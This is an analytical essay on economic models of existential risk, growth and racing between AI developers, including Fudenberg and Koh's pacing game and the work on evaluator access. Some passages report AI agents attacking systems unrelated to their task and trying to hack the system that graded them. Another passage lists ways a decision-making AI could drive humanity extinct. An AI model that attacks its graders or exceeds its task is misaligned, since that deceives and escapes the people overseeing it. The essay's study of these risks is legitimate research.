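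The argument depends on technology eventually reaching a safe level. If the hazard never falls towards zero, a catastrophe is certain at any speed of growth, and faster growth changes only when it happens. Stagnation also ends in catastrophe, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that every level of technology carries some hazard.

They expect safety to come from wealth. In the version of their model with a safety policy, the hazard rate is

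δ = δ̄A^α x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1

Here *A* is the most society could consume, and *x* is the share it does consume. Society gives up the rest for safety. The constant δ̄ sets the overall level of danger. Suppose α = 1, β = 2, and better technology quadruples *A*. If *x* stays the same, the hazard quadruples. If society halves *x*, the hazard stays the same and consumption doubles. If it cuts *x* to a quarter of its original value, consumption stays the same and the hazard falls by three quarters.

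Richer people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so the planner gives up a growing share of output for safety. The hazard can therefore rise at first and fall later, a pattern that Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve. Faster growth brings the safer period forward if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer.

### When faster growth is more dangerous

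Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample themselves. It assumes that protective policies and tools improve over time at a rate that doesn't depend on the rest of technology, and that the hazard rate at time *t* is *A*/(1 + *t*)², where *A* is the level of technology. If technology stays at its starting level of 1, the total hazard is 1 and the chance of survival is 37 percent. If it grows as the square root of 1 + *t*, the total hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is 14 percent. If it grows in proportion to 1 + *t* or faster, the chance of survival is zero. Whether to speed up technology therefore depends on whether safety requires better technology and more wealth, or just time.

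Step risk weakens the argument for speed in another way. If each new experiment carries a fixed risk, going faster only brings the same risks forward, while stopping avoids the risk from the remaining experiments. If rushed experiments are more dangerous, going faster raises the total risk.

An invented example shows how the two kinds of risk combine. Society is ten levels away from permanent safety. Until it gets there, it faces a state hazard of 1 percent a year and a step hazard of 1 percent a year multiplied by the square of its speed, in levels per year. At one level a year, the journey takes ten years and carries an 18 percent risk. The risk is 22 percent at either half a level or two levels a year, and 35 percent at a quarter of a level a year. If the state hazard were only 0.25 percent a year, half a level a year would be the safest speed. With no state hazard, going slower would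 always reduce the risk.

In the revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high. The business newsletter 2PM, in *On “Existential Risk and Growth”* (2026), takes this as a case against slowing down at all. But a passage it quotes from the paper supports only the weaker conclusion that the safest growth rate is above zero as long as there is any state risk. That rate may still be below the current one, depending on how much of the risk is state risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which models an AI takeoff, assumes that half of the risk is state risk.

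### What a true threshold changes

If the only danger is an unknown threshold that triggers a catastrophe when society crosses it, there is no state risk that moving faster could reduce. The probability of crossing the threshold is the same at any speed, and stagnating below it is safe.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue against stagnation by imagining a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. They expect the world would then relive the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century, and enough replays would presumably end in catastrophe. This is convincing for nuclear standoffs, which could end differently the second time. But a threshold stays in the same place, so if the world did not cross it the first time, it would not cross it in a replay either.

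A reader made a similar objection to an earlier draft in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. If growth stopped for 1,000 years, the reader expected the hazard to drop nearly to zero, because nobody would be inventing dangerous technologies. Stopping research would reduce the hazard from new inventions but not from existing nuclear weapons, so the size of the drop depends on how much of today's hazard comes from each.

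A threshold could also mark the point where a state risk begins. Suppose the hazard is zero below level 50, then 2 percent a year until some much higher level, where it returns to zero. Below 50, society is safe if it stops, contrary to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's assumption that every level carries a hazard. Above 50, stopping is the worst choice, and society should either go back or hurry on to the higher safe level. Society may not know whether it has passed 50, because at 2 percent a year there is an even chance that no catastrophe occurs for 35 years.

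### Decisive and accumulative failures

Growiec and Prettner apply both kinds of danger to AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people and has taken over the important decisions. They describe five ways in which this could go wrong:

1. The AI does not care about people at all, and humanity dies out immediately.
2. The AI values only some of the things people need. It might see no reason to provide fresh water or oxygen, for example, and people die once it has the technology to stop providing them.
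3. The AI also values something lethal, such as a bacterium that is useful for producing energy, and people die when it starts producing it.
4. The side effects of rapid growth build up, and the hazard rate rises smoothly.
5. The AI stops working, leaving people dependent on machines that they cannot maintain. This may or may not be an existential catastrophe.

Growiec and Prettner link the first three to what Kasirzadeh (2025) calls decisive existential risk, and the fourth to accumulative existential risk. In the second case, the probability of survival is 1 until the new technology arrives and 0 afterwards, so the danger has a threshold, even if that threshold is many years away.

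"Accumulative" does not have to mean smooth, however. Growiec and Prettner's examples of accumulating threats include greenhouse gases, which in Barrett's climate model lead to a sudden catastrophe at a threshold. The smooth hazard in the fourth case is a modelling choice. They use two functions for it, where *C* is consumption:

m = ε log C

m = m̄(1 − e^(−ζ(C − 1)))

The first rises without limit as the economy grows, and ε sets how strongly it responds to consumption. The second levels off at a maximum of m̄ a year, and ζ sets how quickly it gets there. Both assume the AI does nothing to reduce the danger, because its values were fixed before anyone recognised the danger.

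With the first function, eventual extinction is certain, and faster growth brings it closer. If consumption starts at 1 and ε is 0.0001, humanity can expect to survive for 229 years at 30 percent annual growth and twice as long at 7.5 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner avoids this outcome by spending more on safety as society gets richer.

Growiec and Prettner then ask how much risk a planner should accept in return for 30 percent annual growth instead of 1.75 percent. The table gives their answers for a discount rate of 3 percent and what they consider a realistic degree of risk aversion.

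| Form of the risk | Most that the planner accepts |
|---|---|
| Extinction at the moment of takeover | 0.28% chance |
| Extinction 50 years later, plus a 0.003% chance at takeover | 1.2% chance of the later extinction |
| Certain extinction at a known date | No earlier than 196 years after takeover |
| A hazard that levels off | A maximum of 0.0088% a year |
| A hazard that rises without limit | Practically none |

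(One passage in the paper gives the first figure as 0.0028 percent, but the table and the discussion give 0.28 percent.) For the last case, Growiec and Prettner say the planner should "never" develop the AI, though they note an exception if ε is extremely close to zero.

The first four limits all express the same tolerance for loss. At a discount rate of 3 percent, everything after year 196 makes up 0.28 percent of the value of the future. Extinction in year 50 would destroy about 22 percent of that value, so a 1.2 percent chance of it reduces the expected value of the future by slightly less than 0.28 percent. A permanent hazard of 0.0088 percent a year reduces it by about 0.29 percent. For a single planner who discounts the future, the timing of a risk matters only because it affects how much value the risk would destroy.

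The limit is so low because, with the assumed utility function, even unlimited growth adds very little. The published figures imply that today's consumption already provides about 99.5 percent of the highest possible utility. With logarithmic utility, which has no maximum, the acceptable chance of immediate extinction rises from 0.28 percent to 45 percent. With higher risk aversion, it falls to about 0.001 percent. The results therefore depend much more on how people value wealth than on whether the danger is decisive or accumulative.

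### How much to spend if small efforts achieve nothing

In Growiec and Prettner's logarithmic case, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year if that completely removed a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. Jones asks how much to spend when money removes only part of the risk.

In his baseline case, there is a 1 percent risk of extinction at the end of a decade, and spending can remove up to half of that risk. He values a life at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1 percent of GDP, but it is zero in a third of them.

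These shares look too high for the assumptions. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years adds up to about 1.6 years of GDP, or $134,000 per person in the United States. In return, the risk falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. Jones measures income in ten-year periods but uses a value of life of 180 *years* of consumption, which makes a life worth ten times too much relative to income.

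With consistent units, the first dollar of spending in the baseline case returns only about 40 cents, so the best amount is zero. The case for spending is much stronger if the risk is larger. In a survey that Jones cites, AI researchers' median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At 5 percent, the best amount in the corrected model is about 8 percent of GDP a year.

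Suppose a threshold replaces Jones's exponential curve. The risk is still 5 percent and half of it is removable, but spending achieves nothing until it reaches a critical level, where the whole removable half disappears. Jones tests whether to spend anything by looking at the return on the first dollar. That works on his curve because later dollars always achieve less than the first. With a threshold, the first dollar achieves nothing by itself, so applying the same test would lead to spending nothing, even if reaching the critical level cost little.

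The planner must instead compare the total cost of reaching the threshold with the total benefit. With the corrected units, reaching it is worthwhile if it costs up to 23 percent of GDP a year for ten years. The planner should spend exactly what the threshold requires, whether that is 3 percent or 20 percent, but should spend nothing if it requires 25 percent. A government that spent the 8 percent recommended for the smooth curve would waste all of it if the threshold were at 10 percent.

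If the planner does not know where the threshold is, the risk again falls gradually with spending, and the best amount depends heavily on how wide a range the threshold could lie in. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and 20 percent of GDP a year, the planner should spend 19 percent. If the range extends to 30 percent, the planner should spend less than 1 percent, because each dollar is then less likely to be the one that reaches the threshold.

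### Learning while adoption grows

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) let society learn about the danger while it adopts a new technology, whereas the planner in the models so far has had to act on fixed odds. The technology speeds up output growth but may lead to a disaster, after which some of the industries that use it cannot switch back. The damage increases with the technology's capability.

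In their numerical example, there is initially a 20 percent chance that the technology is the disastrous kind. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. Each year without a disaster therefore lowers the probability that one is still to come, to 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40.

The planner adopts the technology slowly at first and faster later, starting with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage. If the old technology grows by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, the formula gives adoption in about 3 percent of industries after 20 years, 29 percent after 30 and all of them shortly after 40. If the new technology grows by 3.8 percent, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth justifies more caution because it also increases the damage from a disaster, and because it makes the loss from a short delay small compared with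 the long-term gains.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach nearly the opposite conclusion because they assume that society already faces a hazard. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the old technology is perfectly safe, so delaying adoption of the new one reduces output but not safety. Firms adopt the new technology too soon because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman propose taxing its use or temporarily banning it in the industries where it could do the most harm.

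The case for waiting also depends on how society learns. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence arrives at the same rate however many industries use the technology, because people can recognise many harmful uses before a full rollout. But if the danger lies at an unknown capability threshold and society can learn only from experience, it could spend a century safely at capability level 40 and learn nothing about whether level 50 is safe. It would have to move to 50 to find out.

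Research can make waiting useful even then. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) points out that scaling up a technology slowly gives people time to develop laws, institutions and technical protections, and that harms may be harder to reduce once the technology is widely used. If society learned from ten years of research at 40 that the threshold was not below 60, it could then advance to 60 without risk. But if it faced a 2 percent hazard each year while it waited, those ten years would carry an 18 percent risk of catastrophe.

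## Fudenberg and Koh's race above a rising safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026) replaces the single planner of the growth models with two competing firms. The safety threshold also rises over time as safety improves, so a level of capability that is dangerous today may be safe later. The hazard can jump at the threshold, rise gradually beyond it, or do both, so we can change the shape of the risk curve without changing the rest of the race.

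### The calls to pace the frontier

The paper cites two appeals from inside the AI industry. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed one of them, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They warned that progress might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

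Anthropic's chief executive made a more detailed proposal in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argues for slowing down because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He proposes that each company give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and Anthropic committed to doing so regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments.

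The heads of rival companies backed the call. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust suit, filed within days, that accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption from antitrust liability, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

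On 29 September, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the accord's message is that the companies should press ahead and police themselves. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and does not address the pace of development.

### Two firms and a moving threshold

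In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each of the two firms chooses at every moment how fast to raise its capability, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). The safety threshold rises at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. A firm that paces stays on the threshold by moving at speed *g*. Both firms can see the threshold and each other's capability.

The danger depends on *D*, the distance between the more capable firm and the threshold. The hazard rate is

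λ(D) = 0 if D ≤ 0

λ(D) = λ₀ + φ(D) if D > 0

Here λ₀ is the size of the jump at the threshold. The function φ starts at zero, never decreases and is concave, so it never gets steeper as *D* grows. With φ = 0 the hazard is a pure jump, and with λ₀ = 0 it rises gradually from zero. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it. The hazard above the threshold is a state risk, but a pause ends it once safety catches up.

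A firm's profit at each moment is

profit = e^(a × own capability − b × rival's capability), with a > b > 0

Suppose *a* = 2 and *b* = 1. One unit of progress by a firm multiplies its profit by e², or about 7.4, and one unit by its rival divides that profit by e, or about 2.7. If both advance by one unit, each firm's profit rises by a factor of about 2.7. Unlike teams competing for a fixed prize, both firms therefore earn more when both advance, as long as no disaster happens.

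The unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. Fudenberg and Koh's examples use a discount rate *r* of 3 per unit of time. That would be an implausible 300 percent a year if the unit were one year, but 30 percent a year if it were ten years. The numbers illustrate how the model works and are not estimates for real firms.

### When firms race and when they pace

Start with both firms on the threshold. If they pace forever, each firm's profit grows at the rate *g*(*a* − *b*) without any danger. If they race forever, it grows at the faster rate *a* − *b* until a disaster ends it. The present values, as multiples of a firm's initial profit per unit of time, are

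both pace: 1 / (r − g(a − b))

both race: 1 / (r − (a − b) + h)

Here *h* is the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing exactly as valuable as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise. For a pure jump, *h* is the size of the jump. Otherwise it is an average of the hazards that the firms face as they get further from the threshold, with more weight on early hazards because firms discount later profits and may not survive to earn them.

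Fudenberg and Koh first look for Markov perfect equilibria. In these Nash equilibria, each firm responds only to the current capabilities and the current threshold, and its strategy has to be a best response from every starting position, including positions that the firms would never reach. Their first theorem compares the effective hazard with two cutoffs:

| Effective hazard | With a = 2, b = 1, g = 0.5 | With a = 2, b = 1, g = 0.9 | Result |
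|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(a − b) | Below 0.5 | Below 0.1 | Racing is an equilibrium, lasting pacing is not |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.1 to 0.2 | Both are equilibria |
| Above (1 − g)a | Above 1.0 | Above 0.2 | Pacing is an equilibrium, racing from every position is not |

The lower cutoff is the hazard *h* at which the two firms value racing and pacing equally. Racing adds (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) to the growth rate of their profits, and it is worth the danger only if *h* is smaller than that. When *h* is below the cutoff, no promise to pace can last, because a firm that starts level with its rival can race and set the frontier itself. The rival cannot go any faster, so the racing firm gets at least the racing payoff whatever the rival does.

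The upper cutoff comes from the choice of a leader whose rival always races. If the leader slows to speed *g*, its profit grows more slowly by (1 − *g*)*a*. This is the full effect of the progress it gives up, because the rival advances at the same speed either way. But the leader also avoids the hazard for as long as it stays ahead. Above the cutoff, avoiding the hazard outweighs the lost profit even though the rival never slows down, so racing can no longer be the best choice from every position.

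Between the cutoffs, the leader's best choice depends on how the rival will behave once it draws level. Suppose *g* = 0.5, *r* = 3 and the hazard jumps straight to 0.9, which would mean a 59 percent chance of disaster within one unit of time. A leader on the threshold is 0.1 ahead of a racing follower. If the leader races too, its expected payoff is 0.345. If it paces, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. The leader then gets 0.370 if both pace from that point, but only 0.340 if the follower keeps racing and the leader has to resume racing. The initial slowdown is therefore worthwhile only in the first of these two equilibria.

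Above the upper cutoff, two firms that are exactly level can still be stuck racing. If one slows down, the other still sets the frontier, so the first loses profit without reducing the hazard. The theorem rules out an equilibrium in which firms race whatever their positions, because a firm with a small lead would stop racing. It doesn't show that pacing is the only other equilibrium.

The pacing equilibrium does not lead to safety from every starting point. Firms that are level with each other and slightly above the threshold pause until safety catches up, then pace. If they are too far above it, they race forever, because waiting would give up too much growth and expose them to the hazard for too long. A follower always races until it catches up with the leader.

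### A jump and a slope with the same effective hazard

To compare the two shapes fairly, we can set a pure jump of 0.9 against a hazard that rises in a straight line from zero. At *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 3, a straight line with a slope of about 6.41 also has an effective hazard of 0.9. Racing is then equally valuable on both curves, and both lie between the cutoffs. For a straight line with slope κ, the effective hazard is the value of *h* that satisfies

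1 / (r − a + b + h) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−(r − a + b)t − κ(1 − g)t²/2) dt

The table, worked out from the model's formulas at *g* = 0.5, shows how the two curves differ.

| | Pure jump | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard just above the threshold | 0.9 | Close to 0 |
| Hazard after racing for one unit of time | 0.9 | 3.2 |
| Effective hazard for patient firms (r = 2) | 0.9 | 1.12 |
| Effective hazard for firms in the example (r = 3) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
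| Effective hazard for impatient firms (r = 8) | 0.9 | 0.41 |
| Furthest distance at which level firms turn back (r = 3) | 0.06 | 0.65 |

Patience makes no difference with a pure jump, because the danger is the same early in the race as later. With the straight line, most of the danger comes later. Patient firms with *r* = 2 give that later danger more weight. Their effective hazard is above the upper cutoff of 1.0, so racing is no longer an equilibrium. Impatient firms with *r* = 8 care mainly about the early, almost harmless part of the race. Their effective hazard is below 0.5, and no agreement to pace can last.

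The shape also affects whether firms can recover from a mistake. With the pure jump, level firms turn back only if they are less than 0.06 above the threshold, a distance they cover in about an eighth of a unit of time when racing. Beyond that point, they face the full hazard of 0.9 whether they race on or wait for safety to catch up, but their profits grow only if they race. With the straight line, racing on raises the hazard and pausing steadily reduces it, so firms turn back from ten times as far.

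With a pure jump in hazard, a leader already above the threshold either makes way for the follower immediately or races forever. Each further moment of racing carries the same hazard and brings the same proportional growth, so a leader that would eventually make way gains nothing by waiting. With a rising hazard, the leader may race for a while and then pause, because a little more growth near the threshold adds little danger. Fudenberg and Koh find this behaviour with *g* = 0.9 and a slope of 4.8, where the effective hazard of 0.2018 is just above the upper cutoff of 0.2. A smooth risk curve can therefore lead the leader to accept danger deliberately for a time, even when the firms will eventually pace.

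### What faster safety progress can and cannot do

When *g* rises, racing firms pull away from the threshold more slowly, which makes racing less dangerous if the hazard rises with distance. But pacing firms also grow faster, so racing has less of an advantage over pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that with a concave risk curve, the second effect is at least as strong as the first, so faster safety progress never makes pacing harder to sustain.

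On the straight line with a slope of 6.41, increasing *g* from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the effective hazard from 0.90 to 0.62. The upper cutoff falls further, from 1.0 to 0.6, and is now below the hazard, so racing stops being an equilibrium. The same happens with a pure jump if safety progress is fast enough. With a jump of 0.15, for example, racing is the only equilibrium at *g* = 0.5, racing and pacing are both equilibria at *g* = 0.9, and pacing is the only equilibrium at *g* = 0.95.

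When the danger rises slowly, however, faster safety progress alone may never end the race. With a slope of 3, the effective hazard is 0.51 at *g* = 0.5 and 0.13 at *g* = 0.9, both between the cutoffs. Racing remains an equilibrium at every value of *g* below 1 for this slope, and for all slopes up to 4 in the example. With a slope below 2, pacing never becomes an equilibrium, because racing firms stay close to the threshold, where the danger is too small to outweigh the extra profit.

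If two level firms are each convinced that the other will race, they also remain stuck as described earlier, however fast safety advances. Government funding for safety research may therefore make pacing possible without leading any firm to pace itself.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

AI companies test and use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a deployment lag, *L*, during which a rival can't see a new model. Profits and danger depend only on deployed models. Each firm starts on the pacing path and stays on it until it sees that the other has sped up, after which it races forever.

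A firm that secretly starts racing gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival can react. The rival can then race too but never catch up, so the firm keeps the lead and the extra profit until a disaster happens. Longer lags therefore make cheating more attractive. If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails at every lag, including zero. If it is above the upper cutoff, pacing holds at every lag, because racing is too dangerous to be worthwhile even if the firm is never caught.

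Between the cutoffs, firms can sustain pacing only up to a maximum lag. For pure jumps at *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 3, the formula gives a maximum of 0.09 units of time at a hazard of 0.6, 0.35 at 0.8 and 0.61 at 0.9. In the last case, a cheating firm can build up a hidden lead of 0.3 before pacing stops being worthwhile. Better monitoring is thus most valuable when racing is only slightly worse than pacing.

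Evaluators with employee-like access would shorten the lag, and Fudenberg and Koh give METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, as an example of who could do this. Amodei describes such access as the key to verifying any commitment to pace. The model supports this only for hazards between the cutoffs and firms that are already pacing. Racing by both firms is a Nash equilibrium at every lag, hazard and speed of safety progress. Evaluators can reassure a firm that its rival is keeping a promise to pace, but if the rival is racing, they will only confirm that it is.

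The assumption that only deployed models are dangerous is doubtful. In the incident that alarmed Amodei, the agents tried to hack into the system that graded them, which suggests that a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. A firm's hidden progress could then cause a disaster before its rival could respond.

### Threats, turn-taking and a limit on disaster

Firms can also respond to the whole history of the race, not just its current state. Under a "grim trigger" strategy, both firms pace until one departs from the agreed path, and then both race forever. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this strategy sustains permanent pacing if and only if, at every later point, each firm values pacing at least as much as mutual racing. The result covers a wide class of profit functions but requires that the hazard never exceed (1 − *g*)*a*, so that the threat to race is credible.

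With the exponential profits used so far, this condition is the same as the lower cutoff, so even the harshest credible threat doesn't allow firms to pace at a lower hazard than before. If the effective hazard is 0.4 and the lower cutoff is 0.5, a threat to race doesn't deter the other firm, because it already prefers a race.

Instead of pacing, firms that cooperate may also take turns, with one racing while the other waits. This is an equilibrium if the hazard is a pure jump between the cutoffs and *r* + λ₀ is less than *a*, as could happen with *g* = 0.5, *r* = 1.2 and a hazard of 0.6. Each firm waits because its own turn will come. Both expect more profit than from pacing, but their development takes them above the threshold, so an agreement that suits both firms is not always safe.

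Another theorem shows that two firms starting on the threshold always race if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff and the firms discount the future heavily enough. This holds in every equilibrium in which each firm's choices remain best after every possible history. The discounting condition is *r* + *h* > (*a*² + *b*²)/(*a* − *b*), or *r* + *h* > 5 in the example, so it doesn't hold at *r* = 3 with *g* = 0.5. Permanent pacing is still impossible at those values, but the theorem doesn't establish whether the firms might mix racing and waiting.

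The same theorem limits the probability of disaster by any given date when *r* is above *a* and *g* is above 0.5. A firm can guarantee itself a certain payoff by racing. Sometimes it can do better by pausing, because its rival would also lose everything in a disaster and so has reason to avoid one. Firms would not accept an equilibrium so dangerous that their expected profits fell below these guarantees, and this limits the total hazard.

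This ceiling can be high because it has to cover every equilibrium. The calculation assumes that the danger comes as late as possible before the chosen date and that none comes after it, even if no real path of development looks like that. If a firm can guarantee itself no more than the racing payoff, the ceiling equals the danger of a full race.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Pacing is perfectly safe in the model because firms know exactly where to stop. If they misjudged the threshold slightly and paced just above it forever, the pure jump of 0.9 would reduce each firm's payoff from 0.40 to 0.29, which is worse than the 0.345 from racing. On the straight line, pacing 0.01 too high would add a hazard of only 0.06 and lower the payoff to 0.39, although disaster would still be certain in the long run. Staying 0.05 below the estimated threshold would cost about 5 percent of profits,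 which is a cheap precaution against a jump, but each firm would have to trust the other not to use up the margin.

In *Racing to Ruin*, a companion paper from July, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study the step risk from a threshold at an unknown position. In their model, a firm that stops cannot restart. If firms immediately see when a rival stops, and the hazard eventually becomes high enough, development stops in every equilibrium. Each firm can stop knowing that its rival will notice and stop too.

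With the exponential profits from the September model and a hazard that rises with capability, the July paper's conditions imply that firms stop when the hazard reaches *a*, or 2 in the example, as a monopolist would. Two firms advancing together would do better to stop at *a* − *b*, or 1. Competition therefore takes the firms too far here, though not to certain disaster.

This result changes if news that a rival has stopped takes too long to arrive. Racing forever then becomes an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain. But faster monitoring does not always help. When firms suspect that a rival may be irrational and never stop, quicker news can at first make stopping less likely, because a firm loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped before it stops too. In the September model, by contrast, a shorter lag never makes pacing harder to sustain.

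A concave hazard curve never steepens, so it rules out a hazard that is negligible just above the threshold and grows ever faster further away. Amodei's fear that a swarm as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could cause catastrophic damage is a reason to consider that kind of hazard. Suppose that the hazard is 20*D*², with *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 3. The first small step above the threshold then adds almost no hazard. Two firms that agreed to stay 0.065 above the threshold would each get about 0.41, slightly more than the 0.40 from pacing on it, but they would face a hazard of 0.08 forever. Their agreement would hold back the race, but disaster would still come eventually.

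The argument in *Racing to Ruin* that firms stop when they can see each other stop extends to any number of firms. The cutoffs in the September model, which has two firms, are harder to extend. If a third firm's progress reduced profits by as much as the second's, the lower cutoff would presumably depend on *a* − 2*b*. This is zero in the example, so progress by all three firms would no longer raise anyone's profit, and all three would prefer pacing to racing at any positive hazard. In Gan's model, by contrast, more labs make each lab race harder, because they compete for a prize that goes to whoever arrives early. Whether a crowded industry is more dangerous depends on how profits respond to rivals, which the two-firm model cannot settle.

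In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the safety threshold rises at speed *g* even if both firms stop work. Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because AI models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, whereas today's can teach them a lot. If safety research depends on having capable models to study, *g* would be low at low capability, and an early pause would achieve less than Fudenberg and Koh predict. But a pause might also raise *g* by freeing researchers and computing power for safety work.

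Firms that can influence *g* face another public good problem. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the value of pacing from 0.400 to 0.417 for both firms, whichever one pays for the research. Both could therefore keep to the agreed pace and still spend too little on the research that determines it.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster costs a firm only its future income, so a firm can never end up with less than zero. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, by contrast, find that above a critical market size firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. Harm to everyone else has no effect on Fudenberg and Koh's cutoffs. With a pure jump to 0.3, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 3, both firms get 0.435 from racing and 0.40 from pacing, so they race, although the public could expect a disaster within about three units of time.

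A regulator could correct this by making firms pay for some of that harm. In this example, pacing would become the better choice only if a disaster cost each firm an extra amount equal to its current profit over 0.27 units of time. The regulator might be unable to collect such a penalty after a catastrophe, but it could get the same effect by charging firms slightly more than 8 percent of their profits while they are above the threshold, provided it could tell where the threshold was.

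## How smooth risk can also produce sudden racing

In Fudenberg and Koh's race model, behaviour changes at the cutoffs whether the danger jumps at the safety threshold or rises gradually above it. A sudden change in behaviour therefore does not prove that the risk curve has a threshold. It can also come from the size of the prize, the number of competitors, or a modeller's decision to allow only two choices.

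### A small change in the stakes

In an invented example, two developers each choose to pause or race. The probability of catastrophe is 15 percent if one or both race and zero if neither does. A developer that races alone is certain to win. If both race or both pause, each has an even chance of winning. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0.2, and a catastrophe is worth −*C* to each developer. The table gives one developer's expected payoff.

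| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | 0.6 | 0.17 − 0.15C |
| Developer races | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.51 − 0.15C |

If the rival races, racing is better by 0.34 at any value of *C*, because the developer faces the same 15 percent risk whether it races or pauses. If the rival pauses, racing is better only while *C* is below about 1.67. The game is therefore a prisoners' dilemma at *C* = 1.6 and a coordination game at *C* = 1.7, where mutual pausing is also an equilibrium, even though racing is equally likely to cause a catastrophe at both values.

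The safe equilibrium appears suddenly, then gradually becomes easier to reach as *C* rises. At *C* = 1.7, each developer pauses only if it is almost 99 percent sure that its rival will pause too. The required confidence falls to 87 percent at *C* = 2 and 40 percent at *C* = 5.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, derive the general condition for two countries that choose between normal and accelerated development. The country that gets there first receives *A*, the other receives *B*, and both bear an expected cost *c* if either accelerates. A country that doesn't accelerate still beats an accelerating rival with probability *x*. The game is a prisoners' dilemma if

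(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a coordination game if *c* is larger. The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone. In the example it is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The expected cost is 0.15 × (1 + *C*), since a catastrophe also destroys the prize, and it reaches 0.4 at *C* = 1.67.

The same switch can happen without any change in the danger. In a version of their game with many rounds, Abraham and colleagues add the profits that countries earn before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, normal development is stable as long as its profit per round exceeds that of accelerating alone by at least a ninth of the net gain from accelerating.

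Mutual racing is always an equilibrium in the example because a second racer adds no danger. If each project had its own independent 15 percent risk, two would carry a 28 percent risk, and mutual racing would stop being an equilibrium at *C* = 2.07. The shape of the curve between pausing and racing makes no difference because the developers can choose only those two points. A smooth curve and a jump that pass through the same two points produce the same game.

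### States that can only race or pause

Roussel and colleagues' model of a moratorium on superintelligence has the same structure, but luck and a head start also affect who wins. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe −*C*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Racing again carries a 15 percent risk. They chose that figure after comparing expert surveys. The median forecast for extinction in these surveys is often around 5 percent, but more than a third of researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome that bad.

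If both states make the same choice, a state's chance of winning depends on its lead through Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula, with a decisiveness of 1/σ, where σ is technological uncertainty. Racing against a state that pauses is worth an extra 0.15 of lead. If *Q* is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, a state prefers to pause if

rival pauses: C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))Q − 1

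rival races: C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e^(0.15/σ) − 1)Q − 1

These cutoffs separate the four "strategic worlds" that Roussel and colleagues describe. The table shows the values of *C*, calculated from the formulas, at which each world occurs when *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1.

| Lead | Preemption: both race | Trust: both race or both pause | Subversion: leader pauses, laggard races | Safe Harmony: both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
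| 0 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

A clear leader can pause and still probably win, but the laggard's only good chance is to race while the leader pauses. For evenly matched states, mutual pausing first becomes stable at *C* = 1.6. Doubling σ or reducing *W* to 0.7 lowers that figure to about 0.8.

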